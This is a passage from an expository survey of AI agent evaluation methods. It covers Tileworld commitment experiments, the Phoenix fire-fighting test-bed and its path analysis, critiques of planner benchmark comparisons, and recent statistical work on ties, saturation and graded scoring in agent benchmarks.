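| 15 | 6.69 | below 0.0005 |
| 20 | 7.00 | below 0.0005 |
| 30 | 4.91 | below 0.0005 |
| 40 | 3.16 | below 0.0005 |
| 50 | 2.26 | below 0.02 |
| 60 (fastest) | 0.71 | below 0.25 |

The two agents do not differ significantly in the slowest world or in the fastest, so a researcher who tested them in only one of those worlds might have concluded that commitment does not matter. At a rate of 20, the agents differ too consistently for chance to be a plausible explanation. A designer who saw only the average over all eleven rates would correctly conclude that commitment helps, but would not know when it is worth having.

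In the slowest world in the table, the agents' scores varied a great deal from trial to trial because events sometimes allowed an agent to complete every task. This variation hid any small difference between the policies. In the fastest world, the scores hardly varied because both agents failed at nearly everything.

The size of the difference followed a similar pattern. It was always positive, and as the world became faster it rose to a peak and then fell. The largest difference was about 0.11, in an experiment where the highest effectiveness was around 0.65, and Pollack called it "not enormous". The difference and t may peak at different points, because t also depends on how much the scores vary.

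Pollack explains the curve by two competing effects. In a slow world, few new options come up and there is usually enough time to think about them, so ignoring them saves little. As the world speeds up, more options come up and there is less time to consider them, so an agent that filters saves more. But a missed opportunity also does more harm in a faster world. The agent can complete only a small share of the tasks on offer, so succeeding at each one it attempts matters more. Eventually this second effect reduces the advantage of commitment.

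The experiment does not establish this explanation, though it is reasonable, because Pollack varied the speed of the world, which changes both costs at once. Another explanation for the falling part of the curve is that both agents' scores were approaching zero. If the committed agent scores 0.40 and the other scores 0.30, the difference is 0.10. If a faster world cuts both scores to a tenth, the difference shrinks to 0.01, even though the committed agent still scores a third more. Plotting the ratio of the scores as well as the difference would help show how much of the fall comes from this. Varying the cost of thinking while keeping the speed of the world constant would test Pollack's account more directly.

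The ranking of the two extreme agents never reversed, although it does in the simplified case above when thinking takes little time. One likely reason is that Pollack's least committed agent stopped to think about every change it noticed, so it spent more time thinking as the world became faster. In the simplified case, the cautious agent stops only once on each journey.

Pollack also found that the agent's level of commitment affected its performance only within a certain range. Raising commitment above that range did not improve performance, and lowering it below the range did not reduce performance further. This is useful to designers because the exact setting does not matter outside that range.

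### Whether results from a simple world carry over

These findings all came from a grid with tiles, and Pollack claimed only that filtering works "at least within the Tileworld". One of the matters at issue in *Benchmarks, Test Beds, Controlled Experimentation, and the Design of Agent Architectures* (AI Magazine, Vol. 14 No. 4, 1993) was whether such findings apply anywhere else. Steve Hanks, who had attended the NASA workshop, wrote the article with Pollack and Cohen.

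*Ecological Validity* quotes Hanks's criticism of two experiments with Tileworld agents. Hanks did not regard the agents as significant progress in themselves, because their method of planning was feasible only in such a simple world. They had at most four basic actions, and they had complete and accurate information about the world without using any resources to get it. They did not have to consider the indirect effects of their actions, and their goals all had the same form and did not interact strongly.

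This simplicity makes planning much easier. With four actions, there are about a million possible sequences of ten steps, which a computer can search. With twenty actions there are about ten trillion, even before allowing for indirect effects or faulty information, so a planner that works with four actions may be useless with twenty.

Hanks concluded that the experiments need a further argument, which he called an extensibility argument, to connect them to more interesting agents. It has to establish that researchers can study some aspects of the world, such as its rate of change, in isolation from those the test-bed leaves out, and that the principles they find will still hold when the simplifying assumptions no longer apply.

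It is hard to guess whether the principle would hold for commitment. In the real world, a delivery robot must spend time looking around to learn that a request has been cancelled. Caution therefore takes more time, which favours a bold robot. But if the robot's information is often wrong, a bold robot may travel the length of the building for a delivery that nobody requested, and a second look halfway would be worth the time. The Tileworld results cannot show which effect is larger, because agents there got accurate information without spending time on it.

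Psychologists raise a similar objection when they question an experiment's ecological validity, meaning how well it shows how people behave in the real world. Cohen cites Ulric Neisser, who in 1976 criticised experiments that flash an image at a person for a tiny fraction of a second. The image is unrelated to anything before, after or around it, and the person can only start and stop the trials. Neisser accepted that such experiments may reveal something about certain mechanisms of perception, but thought it far from clear how the findings bear on ordinary seeing.

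Pollack defends simple worlds on much the same grounds as Langley, and adds that an abstract world can serve researchers interested in any application, since each can study the features that seem important to their own. Pollack treats the filtering result as a reason to investigate filtering in more complex systems, which is a weaker claim than saying that filtering will work in them.

Cohen also defends controlled experiments against the complaint that AI programs are too complicated for them. Experimenters can let most factors vary at random from trial to trial instead of holding them constant, as they might with the positions of the tiles in Tileworld, and over enough trials the effects of those factors average out. Scientists already run controlled experiments on people, who are also complicated. A related worry, which Cohen traces to Allen Newell, is that an experiment that controls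 all factors but one can produce only small results, each of which applies only to the system studied.

Cohen largely agrees with Hanks about relevance, but says researchers are not solely to blame for trivial results, because methods encourage certain behaviour. Statistics packages, for example, encourage people to search through data until something turns up, and Cohen thinks textbooks like his own carry a similar risk.

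Pollack's experiment partly supplies the argument that Hanks asked for. Kinny and Georgeff had used a simplified Tileworld and a somewhat different version of filtering. When Pollack's group added new kinds of goal, and fuel that the agent used up faster when it carried more tiles, the agent still benefited from commitment. These additions relaxed one assumption on Hanks's list, that all goals have the same form, and partly relaxed another, that goals hardly interact. They did not include information that was unreliable or took resources to obtain. Researchers could keep removing one simplification at a time and checking whether the result holds, but each new world would still be a simulation, which would not satisfy Brooks.

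The shape of the curve is more likely to carry over to other domains than the figures, if anything does. A rate of change of 20 has no obvious equivalent in an office. Pollack expected to see the same two competing effects in other domains, and thought that the position of the peak would show how much an agent there lost by thinking compared with missing opportunities. An experiment in another domain could contradict this prediction, and Chapman's argument about random variation suggests one way it might fail. If delivery requests come in a pattern, such as a rush before lunch, a robot could learn when to reconsider its plans, and the average rate of change would be a poor guide to how committed to them it should be.

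### Letting the agent choose when to reconsider

In Kinny and Georgeff's experiments, the designer chose the agent's level of commitment in advance. A decade later, Schut and Wooldridge considered this impractical when nobody knows at design time how a changing environment will behave, so they built an agent that chooses its level of commitment as it runs.

Their agent repeats a loop. It observes the world, updates its beliefs and decides whether to reconsider. If it decides to do so, it generates options, chooses among them, and makes a new plan if the old one no longer fits. Then it carries out the next step of its plan. To decide whether to reconsider, it treats thinking as one more action, with a value of its own:

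value of thinking = expected benefit − cost of the time it takes

The benefit of thinking is the improvement the agent expects from changing its next action. The agent subtracts the points it would lose while thinking, and thinks only if the resulting value is positive. Otherwise it continues its plan. Suppose a new hole has appeared, and the agent estimates that reconsidering would gain it 1.4 points on average. If thinking takes 2 ticks and each tick loses 0.5 points in missed opportunities, the value is 1.4 − 1 = 0.4, so the agent stops to think. In a busier world, where each tick loses 1 point, the value is 1.4 − 2 = −0.6, so the agent keeps walking. The same rule can therefore make the agent bold in one situation and cautious in another.

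Schut and Wooldridge tested the agent in Tileworld, where it outperformed agents with fixed policies. The rule is more likely to be useful elsewhere than any particular level of commitment, because it does not depend on the speed of one simulated world. But it does depend on good estimates of how the environment changes. Schut and Wooldridge assumed that the agent already knows the probabilities governing these changes and that the probabilities stay constant, which they acknowledged is demanding. In Tileworld the researcher sets the rates of change and can give them to the agent, whereas a robot in an office would have to estimate them from what it sees.

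## How Phoenix was used to explain an agent's success

Phoenix is a test-bed in which agents fight forest fires in a simulated Yellowstone National Park. Paul Cohen's group at the University of Massachusetts built it in the late 1980s, and its world is much more complicated than Tileworld's. The 1989 article *Trial by Fire* presents Phoenix both as a planner that manages fires and as a search for relationships between an agent's design, its behaviour and its environment. To find these relationships, the group needed to know why the agents contained a fire, as well as whether they did.

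### Fires, bulldozers and the fireboss

Drummond and colleagues printed a note for the 1990 NASA workshop in which David Hart and Cohen explained how Phoenix works. The simulator uses a map of the park's elevation, vegetation, roads and rivers. Fires spread faster through brush than through mature forest, and wind, slopes and dry fuel also affect them. Bulldozers fight a fire by digging fireline, a strip cleared of anything that can burn, but the fire sometimes jumps across it.

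An agent called the fireboss directs the bulldozers. It chooses a plan, sends the bulldozers out and gives each one a new stretch of fireline to dig when it finishes the last. The fire keeps burning while the fireboss plans, and if it reaches the fireline before the bulldozers complete a ring, the fireboss must plan again. The bulldozers dig close to the fire in moderate conditions and further away when it is spreading quickly.

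Phoenix avoids some of the simplifications that Hanks criticised in Tileworld. An agent knows only what it has seen or what other agents have told it, its actions may take longer than expected, and the wind can change mid-plan. This realism made the results hard to interpret. In *Automating Path Analysis for Building Causal Models from Data* (1993), Cohen, Carlson and colleagues recall that they congratulated themselves on the chaos at first, then realised they could explain very little of what the fireboss did.

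### Measuring the computer, the planning and the fire

Hart and Cohen built measurements into Phoenix at three levels.

| Level | What Phoenix records |
|---|---|
| Implementation (the computer) | Processor time, idle time, time spent waiting for the disk, memory use, calls to each function |
| Solution (the agents' planning) | How much processor time each agent's thinking takes, how long an action waits before the agent starts it, use of sensors and reflexes |
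| Domain (the fire-fighting) | Forest and houses burned, agents lost, fuel used, fireline dug, time taken to contain the fire |

Suppose the agents contain a fire in 40 hours on one run and 70 on another. The fire-fighting figures might show that the bulldozers dug twice as much fireline in the slower run, which suggests that the first ring failed but not why. The planning figures might show that the bulldozers stood idle because the fireboss was slow to start answering their requests. The computer's figures might then show that one inefficient function was using most of the fireboss's processor time. Phoenix converts processor time into simulated time, so inefficient code gives the fire longer to spread. In that case, the researcher should repair the function and keep the strategy. If the code was efficient but the fireboss was comparing too many plans, the strategy would need to change.

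The fire can also make one run easier than another. Hart and Cohen therefore wrote scripts that set where and when fires start, how the wind changes, how many agents are available, and the agents' speed, fuel and field of view. In one standard scenario, the wind strengthens and turns, so a fire that threatened only forest now threatens populated areas. In another, several fires burn at once and the fireboss has few bulldozers, which must keep refuelling. A researcher can run the same scenario with two versions of the fireboss and compare them. By June 1990, the group had run more than two thousand fire-fighting episodes.

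### Five stages of research, with questions for each

Good measurements are of little use unless the researcher has decided what to find out. In 1988, Cohen and Adele Howe divided AI research into five stages and listed questions that an evaluation should answer at each. The table gives some of these questions.

| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| 1. Turn a topic into a task, with a rough idea of how to do it | Why does the task matter? Does the narrowed task still represent a wider class? What does it leave out? How will anyone recognise a solution? |
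| 2. Design a method | How does it improve on existing methods? What does it assume and rely on? What does it do when it cannot find a good solution? |
| 3. Build a program | Can observers see how it behaves internally? Is it tuned to one example? Can anyone predict its performance in advance? |
| 4. Design experiments | Are there enough examples, and do they differ in kind? What is the standard of comparison? Who decides what counts as good performance? |
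| 5. Run the experiments and analyse them | Did the program perform as predicted? What are its limits? Why does it work? What happens after a small change? |

The results then suggest a new task or method, and the cycle starts again.

Cohen and Howe warned that researchers cannot leave evaluation until the end. For example, Cohen had helped build a program that chose investments, and vaguely planned to compare its portfolios with a professional's. He learned too late that the comparison made no sense, because many different portfolios can be equally good. An expert could judge the program's portfolios directly, but experts may be too generous, and their approval does not show whether the program did better than they would have.

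Designers can also be wrong about why their own system needs a feature. Phoenix agents have quick reflexes, which keep them out of immediate danger, and a slower planning component. The designers expected this difference in speed to justify running the two on separate processors. Cohen, Lesser and Hart, in *Intelligent, Real-time Problem Solving*, report that a mathematical model and simulation experiments contradicted this. Whether a second processor is justified depends on how much of a shared processor's time the more urgent task uses. A reflex that runs every second and takes a thousandth of a second hardly delays planning, but one that takes nine-tenths of a second leaves planning only a tenth of the processor's time.

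### What determined how long a fire burned

In 1992, Hart and Cohen published an experiment on what affects the fireboss's performance. They varied the wind speed and the fireboss's thinking speed, and made a prediction about each. They controlled thinking speed with a setting called the Real Time Knob, which changes how much simulated time passes for each unit of processor time.

Hart and Cohen predicted that slower thinking would make fires take longer to contain and cause more failures, because every bulldozer depends on the fireboss for its next assignment. If the fireboss cannot keep up with the requests, the bulldozers wait and the fire reaches the unfinished ring. The fireboss then has to replan and reassign the bulldozers, and if it is still too slow, the new plan fails as well. Hart and Cohen had designed Phoenix to cope with wind, so they expected it to succeed equally often in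 stronger wind, though the work might take proportionally longer.

Performance got worse as the fireboss's thinking slowed, but the time needed to contain a fire did not rise in a straight line. One would expect this from a bottleneck. If ten requests arrive each hour and each takes three minutes to answer, the fireboss is busy for half the hour. At five minutes each it still keeps up, but at seven minutes it has 70 minutes of work every hour, so the queue keeps growing.

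Hart and Cohen first tried regression, a standard method for predicting one quantity from several others. Their model predicted the results but did not explain how the factors affected one another. For example, stronger wind makes a fire spread faster, so the bulldozers probably have to dig more fireline, which takes time. An ordinary regression treats wind and fireline as separate influences on containment time. With path analysis, the researcher draws arrows to show which factors influence which, then estimates the strength of each influence from the data.

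Cohen and colleagues give the results for 215 fires. Thinking speed here means the fireboss's speed relative to the rate at which fires burn.

| Influence | On | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | Containment time | −0.241 |
| Thinking speed | Number of plans tried | −0.409 |
| Wind speed | Number of plans tried | −0.183 |
| Wind speed | Fireline dug | 0.491 |
| First plan chosen | Number of plans tried | −0.432 |
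| First plan chosen | Fireline dug | 0.219 |
| Number of plans tried | Fireline dug | 0.843 |
| Number of plans tried | Containment time | 0.287 |
| Fireline dug | Containment time | 0.506 |

The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much a quantity varies across the runs. If thinking speed rises by one standard deviation, containment time falls by 0.241 standard deviations, not counting any effect through the other factors. The first plan is a name rather than a quantity, so the signs in its rows depend on how the researchers numbered the plans.

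To find the strength of an indirect influence, one multiplies along the chain of arrows. Where several chains connect two factors, one adds them up. The number of plans affects containment time directly, with a strength of 0.287, and also through the extra fireline:

0.843 × 0.506 = 0.427

Replanning has a total effect of 0.714, more than half of which comes from the extra digging. Thinking speed has a direct effect of −0.241 and an indirect effect, through the number of plans, of −0.409 × 0.714, or −0.292. A faster fireboss saves time, and a little more than half of the saving comes from using fewer plans.

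Cohen's group also drew a fuller diagram that includes how busy the fireboss was. The arrow from thinking speed to busyness has a strength of −0.913, and the arrow from busyness to number of plans has a strength of 0.379. A slow fireboss was busy more of the time, and a busy one tended to go through more plans, as the bottleneck explanation predicts. With this extra step, the estimated correlation between thinking speed and containment time is −0.488, close to the measured −0.484. The group could check the explanation only because Phoenix recorded the fireboss's workload as well as the fire damage.

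### Why wind seemed not to matter

Wind was the one factor that the diagram fitted badly. Adding up its chains gives

(0.491 × 0.506) + (−0.183 × 0.714) = 0.118

so stronger wind should go with somewhat longer containment times. The measured correlation was −0.053, which is close to none at all. Taken at face value, this would mean that fires are no harder to put out in a strong wind.

The explanation is the time limit on each run. The simulator stopped after 150 hours, according to a lecture slide, the University of St Andrews' *Sampling bias in Phoenix*. A fire still burning at that point had no containment time, so the analysis left it out. This happened much more often in high winds, so the high-wind fires that remained were the easy ones.

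Another slide, the University of St Andrews' *Case Study*, gives sample times. Twelve fires at a wind speed of 3 kilometres per hour took 61 hours on average, and nine at 6 kilometres per hour took 59. If three more fires at the higher speed had still been burning at the cut-off, the average there would be at least 82 hours. The missing fires also count against the prediction that Phoenix would succeed equally often at different wind speeds. They may also explain the odd negative link between wind speed and the number of plans, since a high-wind fire that needed many plans would probably have run past the cut-off.

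The same bias distorted the results of a program that Cohen and colleagues wrote to draw path diagrams automatically. They gave it five of the six measurements, leaving out the first plan, which still allowed more than a million diagrams. After four hours, its two best diagrams both had wind speed influencing thinking speed, which is impossible because the experimenters had set both. The two were correlated in the data, presumably because a slow fireboss seldom contained a high-wind fire in time. The program also missed the effects of thinking speed on the number of plans and of replanning on the amount of fireline. It had scored diagrams partly by how much of the variation in containment time they accounted for, a criterion the researchers had ignored when they drew theirs by hand.

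The hand-drawn diagram depends partly on what the researchers already knew about Phoenix. The evidence is better for the effect of thinking speed, which they controlled, than for the effect of the number of plans, which they only observed. A fire that is difficult for some other reason might both take longer and cause more plans to fail. To test whether the number of plans itself affects the time taken, somebody would have to change how readily the fireboss replans and run the fires again.

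### Tracing failures to earlier repairs

Howe made a change of this kind in a study of what Phoenix does after a plan fails. The planner responds to a failure with a recovery action, which may solve the immediate problem but cause another later. *Detecting and Explaining Dependencies in Execution Traces* (Howe and Cohen, 1996) describes a way to find such cases by searching the records of many runs for failures that follow a particular recovery action unusually often.

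Suppose a particular failure follows 20 of the 50 uses of one recovery action (40%), but only 15 of the 150 uses of the other recovery actions (10%). The action may be causing the failure. Or the planner may use this action mainly when a fire is already out of control, and the failure would have happened anyway.

*Analyzing Failure Recovery to Improve Planner Design* (Howe, 1992) therefore adds three steps after the statistical analysis. The researcher finds the parts of the plans that could connect the action to the failure, works out how those parts might produce the failure, and recommends a change to the planner. Howe applied these steps to one recovery action and one type of failure in Phoenix, then made the recommended change. That removed a source of failure, and the planner failed less often overall. This is better evidence of a cause than the original association, because Howe altered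 the suspected cause and the result changed.

However, an explanation of one version's failures may not hold for the next, even on the same test-bed. In another comparison, the researchers changed how Phoenix selected its recovery actions, and later added two new actions. They were surprised by how few of the associations between actions and failures appeared in more than one version.

### What the method costs

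Explaining Phoenix took years. The group had described the system by 1989, and the experiment on thinking speed appeared in 1992. Cohen and Howe argued in 1988 that AI systems take so long to build that researchers should not drop them before learning all they can from them. That is a good reason to keep studying a finished system, but few groups can spend several years on one agent.

The findings also come from one planner in one environment. Cohen and colleagues say that their results will not necessarily apply to others, although their techniques should. Someone designing a hospital agent cannot use the figure of −0.409. The bottleneck is more useful, because the reasoning behind it applies wherever one agent assigns work to several others under time pressure. In 1988, Cohen and Howe had asked for this kind of generality, which they compared to expecting the sun to rise because one knows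 why it does, rather than because it always has. The designer would still have to test whether the bottleneck matters in a particular hospital.

Hart and Cohen tried to make Phoenix easy for others to use. They built the software in five layers, so that another laboratory could use only the map and fires with its own agents, or use the whole system to repeat their work. But Phoenix ran on Texas Instruments Explorer machines, specialised computers for running Lisp programs, and a laboratory without one could not run the software as distributed. The group later began building many of the test-bed's features into a simulation of a second domain, transport planning.

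Pollack objected to Phoenix's complexity, its close ties to fire-fighting and its lack of a well-defined metric. The first two come with the realism that the group wanted, but the third is a separate problem. If one fireboss loses 50 hectares of forest and no houses, and another loses 10 hectares and two houses, Phoenix has no agreed rule for deciding which did better. In Tileworld, the two could be compared by their points. The lack of such a metric matters less when the aim is to explain a single result, such as containment time, but the choice of result still affects what counts as an improvement. A change that helps the fireboss contain fires sooner could also lead it to let more houses burn.

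## Ranking systems on shared problems, from planners in 2002 to agents in 2026

While the Phoenix group spent years explaining one planner, other researchers began to compare many planners on shared problems. A planner is a program that takes a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, and works out which actions to take, in what order, to reach the goal. It does part of an agent's thinking but does not carry out the plan. Competitions in 1998 and 2000 tested planners on the same problems, written in a common language called PDDL. The judges of the 2000 competition found that "it was impossible to say that any one planner was the best".

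In *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning* (2002), Adele Howe, who had studied Phoenix's failures, and Eric Dahlman tested the assumptions behind such comparisons to find out how far readers could trust them. They ran 13 versions of seven planners on well over a thousand problems, with a limit of 30 minutes each. Because they weren't trying to pick a winner, they replaced the planners' names with random letters.

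### How the choice of problems changes the order

Researchers usually compare planners on a selection of the available problems and assume that the selection does not favour any planner. Howe and Dahlman asked developers which problems they had used while building their planners. Of the nine planners in this part of the study, eight did significantly better on their own development problems than on the rest. When timeouts are excluded, planner H solved 52 of its 61 development problems (85%) but only 234 of the other 889 (26%).

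The developers may have tuned their planners to these problems or chosen easy problems to work on. Tuning would give H an unfair advantage in a comparison on its development problems, while easy problems would help every planner. Howe and Dahlman did not check how the other planners did on H's problems, so the figures fit either explanation.

A second experiment tested the effect on rankings directly. Howe and Dahlman grouped the problems into domains, which are families of problems with the same possible actions, such as delivering packages or stacking blocks. They picked some domains at random, ranked the planners by the number of problems solved, and repeated this ten times for each number of domains. The table shows for how many of the 78 pairs of planners the same planner ranked higher all ten times.

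| Domains in each selection | Pairs always in the same order |
|---|---|
| 5 | 21 (27%) |
| 10 | 20 (26%) |
| 20 | 40 (51%) |
| 30 | 44 (56%) |

Even with thirty domains, about half of the collection, the order of 34 pairs varied, though in some cases only because of ties. Two random halves of a collection share about half their domains, so two laboratories that chose entirely different domains would probably agree less often.

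Even the order in which a PDDL file lists an action's conditions affected whether planners solved a problem. A robot might be able to pick up a box only if its gripper is empty and the box is within reach, and the problem is the same whichever condition comes first. Howe and Dahlman made ten shuffled versions of each of 410 competition problems. Every planner had problems where it solved some versions but failed others, from 3% of the problems for the least sensitive planner to 41% for the most sensitive.

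Some of the problems were also mislabeled. Planner I could not handle conditional effects, where an action's results depend on the situation, but it solved 138 problems labeled as needing that ability. The problems could be solved without it. A reader who trusted the labels would have thought the planner could handle conditional effects.

### Versions, time limits and machines

Researchers usually test the latest version of a rival planner, assuming it is the best. Howe and Dahlman compared several versions of four planners. Only one planner solved more problems in its latest version, with the number rising from 240 to 421. Another planner's total fell from 502 to 441. New versions were usually faster on the problems that both versions could solve, so whether they were better depended on the metric. Howe and Dahlman did not test the assumption that default settings are good enough, because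 earlier studies had shown that settings can greatly change performance.

The assumption about time limits held up. Planners that succeeded usually did so quickly, with median times between 0.1 and 4.3 seconds, and any limit above 15 minutes would have given much the same results. But a time limit can distort results, as the missing high-wind fires in the Phoenix analysis show.

Howe and Dahlman reran the planners on 504 problems using a machine with half the memory and less than half the processor speed. No planner's results changed significantly, and the largest proportional drop was from 122 solved problems to 116. However, the better machine had only 256 megabytes of memory, and some developers were asking for a gigabyte, so the experiment does not cover planners that need a lot of memory.

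The last assumption was that the number of steps in a plan varies between planners and roughly measures the plan's quality. The number did vary, but ranking planners by it gave a different order from ranking them by problems solved. Planner C solved 367 of the 504 problems on the better machine, while no other planner solved more than 285. But on problems where the planners' solutions differed in length, C never found the shortest one, which put it joint last by plan length. Planner F, which its developers had designed to find short plans, found the shortest 319 times.

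These counts relied on each planner's own report that it had succeeded. Howe and Dahlman looked at some of the output and found plans that would not have worked. They asked for a standard output format so that a separate program could check the plans.

They made 15 recommendations. Researchers who claim that a planner is good in general should pick domains at random and include shuffled versions of the problems. They should report trade-offs, such as 12% more computing time for plans that are 30% shorter. The broadest recommendation was to stop looking for the best general-purpose planner and to design each comparison around a prediction made in advance. For example, a developer might predict that a new planner will do better on problems with many interchangeable objects, and choose problems and rival planners to test that.

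### Repeated trials and a stated hypothesis

Bryson, Lowe and Stein proposed in *Hypothesis Testing for Complex Agents* (about 2000) that researchers evaluate agents with the methods psychologists use on people and animals. An agent in a complicated world can seldom find the best action, and its results depend on circumstances it cannot control, so a single run shows little about how well it usually does.

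Their basic design tests each of K systems N times, then compares the variation between systems with the variation between runs of the same system. Suppose one robot delivers 50, 60 and 40 parcels on three days, and another delivers 52, 63 and 41. Their averages are 50 and 52, but each robot's results vary by about 20, so repeating the trial could easily reverse the order.

The researcher also needs a hypothesis to test, usually that the two systems are equally good, as in Pollack's comparison of the most and least committed agents. Bryson and colleagues preferred to report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that 95% of such ranges would contain the true value if the experiment were repeated many times. An interval shows how large the difference might be, as well as whether chance could explain it.

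Hypotheses about the parts of an agent need a different experimental design. A better map might help a robot only if it also has a faster planner. Testing each change separately would miss this, so Bryson and colleagues recommended testing all four combinations of the two changes.

They also proposed a website to hold test environments, agents and results so that other laboratories could repeat the trials. Tileworld was one of the candidate environments. Repeating trials would help with another worry, that a theory of intelligence might seem superior only because the people who built agents with it were skilled. Rosenbloom had made a similar point about architectures at the 1990 workshop.

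### Two agents, 500 tasks and a gap of two points

Suppose agent A passes 380 of 500 tasks and agent B passes 370, which gives pass rates of 76% and 74%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger population of similar tasks. The standard error measures how much a pass rate would typically vary from one such sample to another:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

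Here p is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks. The standard errors are 1.91 points for A and 1.96 for B. If the agents had run on separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√(1.91² + 1.96²) = 2.74 points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference, from −3.4 to +7.4 points, so B could easily be the better agent.

The agents ran on the same tasks, however, so a paired comparison is more precise. It uses only the tasks on which their results differ. Suppose A alone passes b = 35 tasks and B alone passes c = 25. Then

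standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(60 − 0.2) / 500 = 1.55 points

The interval is now −1.0 to +5.0, which is narrower but still includes zero. If the split were 40 to 20, the gap would be 4 points and the interval would run from about 1 to 7, which would be good evidence that A is better. The two agents' separate intervals would still overlap, so the rule advised by Bryson and colleagues, to treat a difference as unreliable whenever the intervals overlap, is too strict here.

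If the agents keep disagreeing on 12% of tasks, a two-point gap reaches the usual threshold for significance at about 1,150 tasks, and a one-point gap at about 4,600. Even with those numbers of tasks, an experiment would detect a true gap of the corresponding size only about half the time.

Repeated runs also help, because part of the error comes from variation between runs of the same agent. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each agent ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which agents fix reported problems in real software. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and one agent's scores ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. When each agent has run only once, a two-point gap between agents may be no larger than the gap between two runs of one agent.

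Repeating runs cannot remove the error that comes from the choice of tasks. In Miller's example, the tasks' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Running each task twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, also argue that standard errors of this kind are inadequate with fewer than a few hundred tasks, and τ-bench has only 50 airline tasks.

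### Ties among the leading agents

The figures on the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified are less favourable than those in the example. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that the top two entries both passed 396 of the 500 tasks. Among the top thirty, neighbouring entries typically differed by one task in total, though there were 61 tasks that one passed and the other failed. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. On a larger set of 2,294 tasks, where pass rates ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly, so the method can find differences when they are large enough.

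All of the top ten passed the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, which left only 164 to distinguish them. Similarly, 52 of the 140 first-round problems in the 1998 planning competition were not solved by any planner. Removing such tasks from a benchmark would spread out the scores and save money, but Liu and colleagues found that it separated no more pairs of agents, because a paired comparison already ignores tasks that both agents pass or both fail.

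In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks. They sorted each top ten into tiers, starting a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the leader of the current one. The top ten on SWE-bench Verified formed three tiers in September 2024, when their scores spanned 19.2 points. Two years later, the top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed a single tier. The top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents work through a computer's command line, also formed one tier.

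Errors in the tests were another reason not to trust the ranking. Stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified rejected 17.7% of a typical agent's answers that had passed the original tests. The original tests inflated scores by amounts that varied by about 2 points between agents. Neighbouring agents were typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, so this variation could change their order.

Correcting the scores reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been exactly tied. Dong and colleagues found that removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so neither the original nor the corrected order of neighbouring agents means much. The correction did help separate the top agents from the rest. Before it, 23 of the top 30 agents were statistically tied with the leader, and afterwards the leading group had five.

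Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer separate the best systems. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, also require the scores to be near the highest level that seems achievable. They call a benchmark stagnant if the best systems are tied but could still improve. They measure saturation with an index:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

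The saturation index S is about 0.02 when the gap equals two standard errors and 0.91 when it equals 0.3 standard errors. Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation (S of at least 0.7) in 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks. High saturation was less common in benchmarks with more test questions. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks did so.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. The calculation uses the square root of the number of questions to stop huge benchmarks from dominating, so a benchmark with 500 questions counts as if it had about 22. When the full number was used instead, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation bands. The order of the benchmarks on the index was much more stable, so the index is better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether one is saturated.

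### What a pass or fail leaves out

More tasks and better tests would reduce the errors, but Dong and colleagues argue that pass/fail scoring also discards information about quality. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to speed up a slow database query. The test measures how long the new query takes, checks that the time is below a limit, and discards it.

They re-ran 13 tasks of this kind with four models, changing the tests only to print the measurement. Three models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tied on pass/fail. On a task about speeding up a financial calculation, all their runs passed, but Claude Opus 5's typical program was 10.9 times as fast as the original, while the other two models' programs were 1.3 times as fast. With only three runs per model on each task, the results are good evidence of a large difference on that task but weak evidence about which model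 is better overall.

Grading against a reference answer also caps the score. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which entrants search for the best solution they can find, and its official score separates the top ten models into three tiers. Dong and colleagues re-scored the same runs, counting each as a pass if it matched the median human contestant. Five models then passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the top ten fell into a single tier. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human but received no credit for the margin. Giving partial credit to runs below the human level did not help, because scores were still capped at that level.

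The usual remedy for tied scores is a harder test, but raising the bar on the same tasks helps separate the best models while leaving weaker ones tied. Dong and colleagues found that a lower bar separated the older models but left the best newer ones tied. When they required models to match the contest winner, the top ten of the newer models split into two tiers, but 89% of the older models scored zero on every contest.

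Dong and colleagues propose a graded score instead:

s = G × min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)))

G is 1 if the result is acceptable and 0 if it is not. J is the measured quantity, such as running time, and J_base and J_ref are its values for a simple baseline and a strong reference solution. The score is 0 at the baseline, 1 at the reference and at most 3. If the original query takes 40 seconds and an expert's version takes 10, J_base is 40 and J_ref is 10.

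| Agent's query | Pass/fail at the expert's time | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds, correct results | 0 | 0 |
| 20 seconds, correct results | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 seconds, correct results | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 seconds, correct results | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 seconds, correct results | 1 | 3 |
| 0.1 seconds, wrong results | 0 | 0 |

The logarithm gives equal credit for equal ratios, so going from 40 seconds to 20 earns as much as going from 20 to 10. The limit of 3 stops one task from dominating the average. Without it, an agent that doubled the original speed would score 693 on a task where the expert's version was only 1.001 times as fast as the original.

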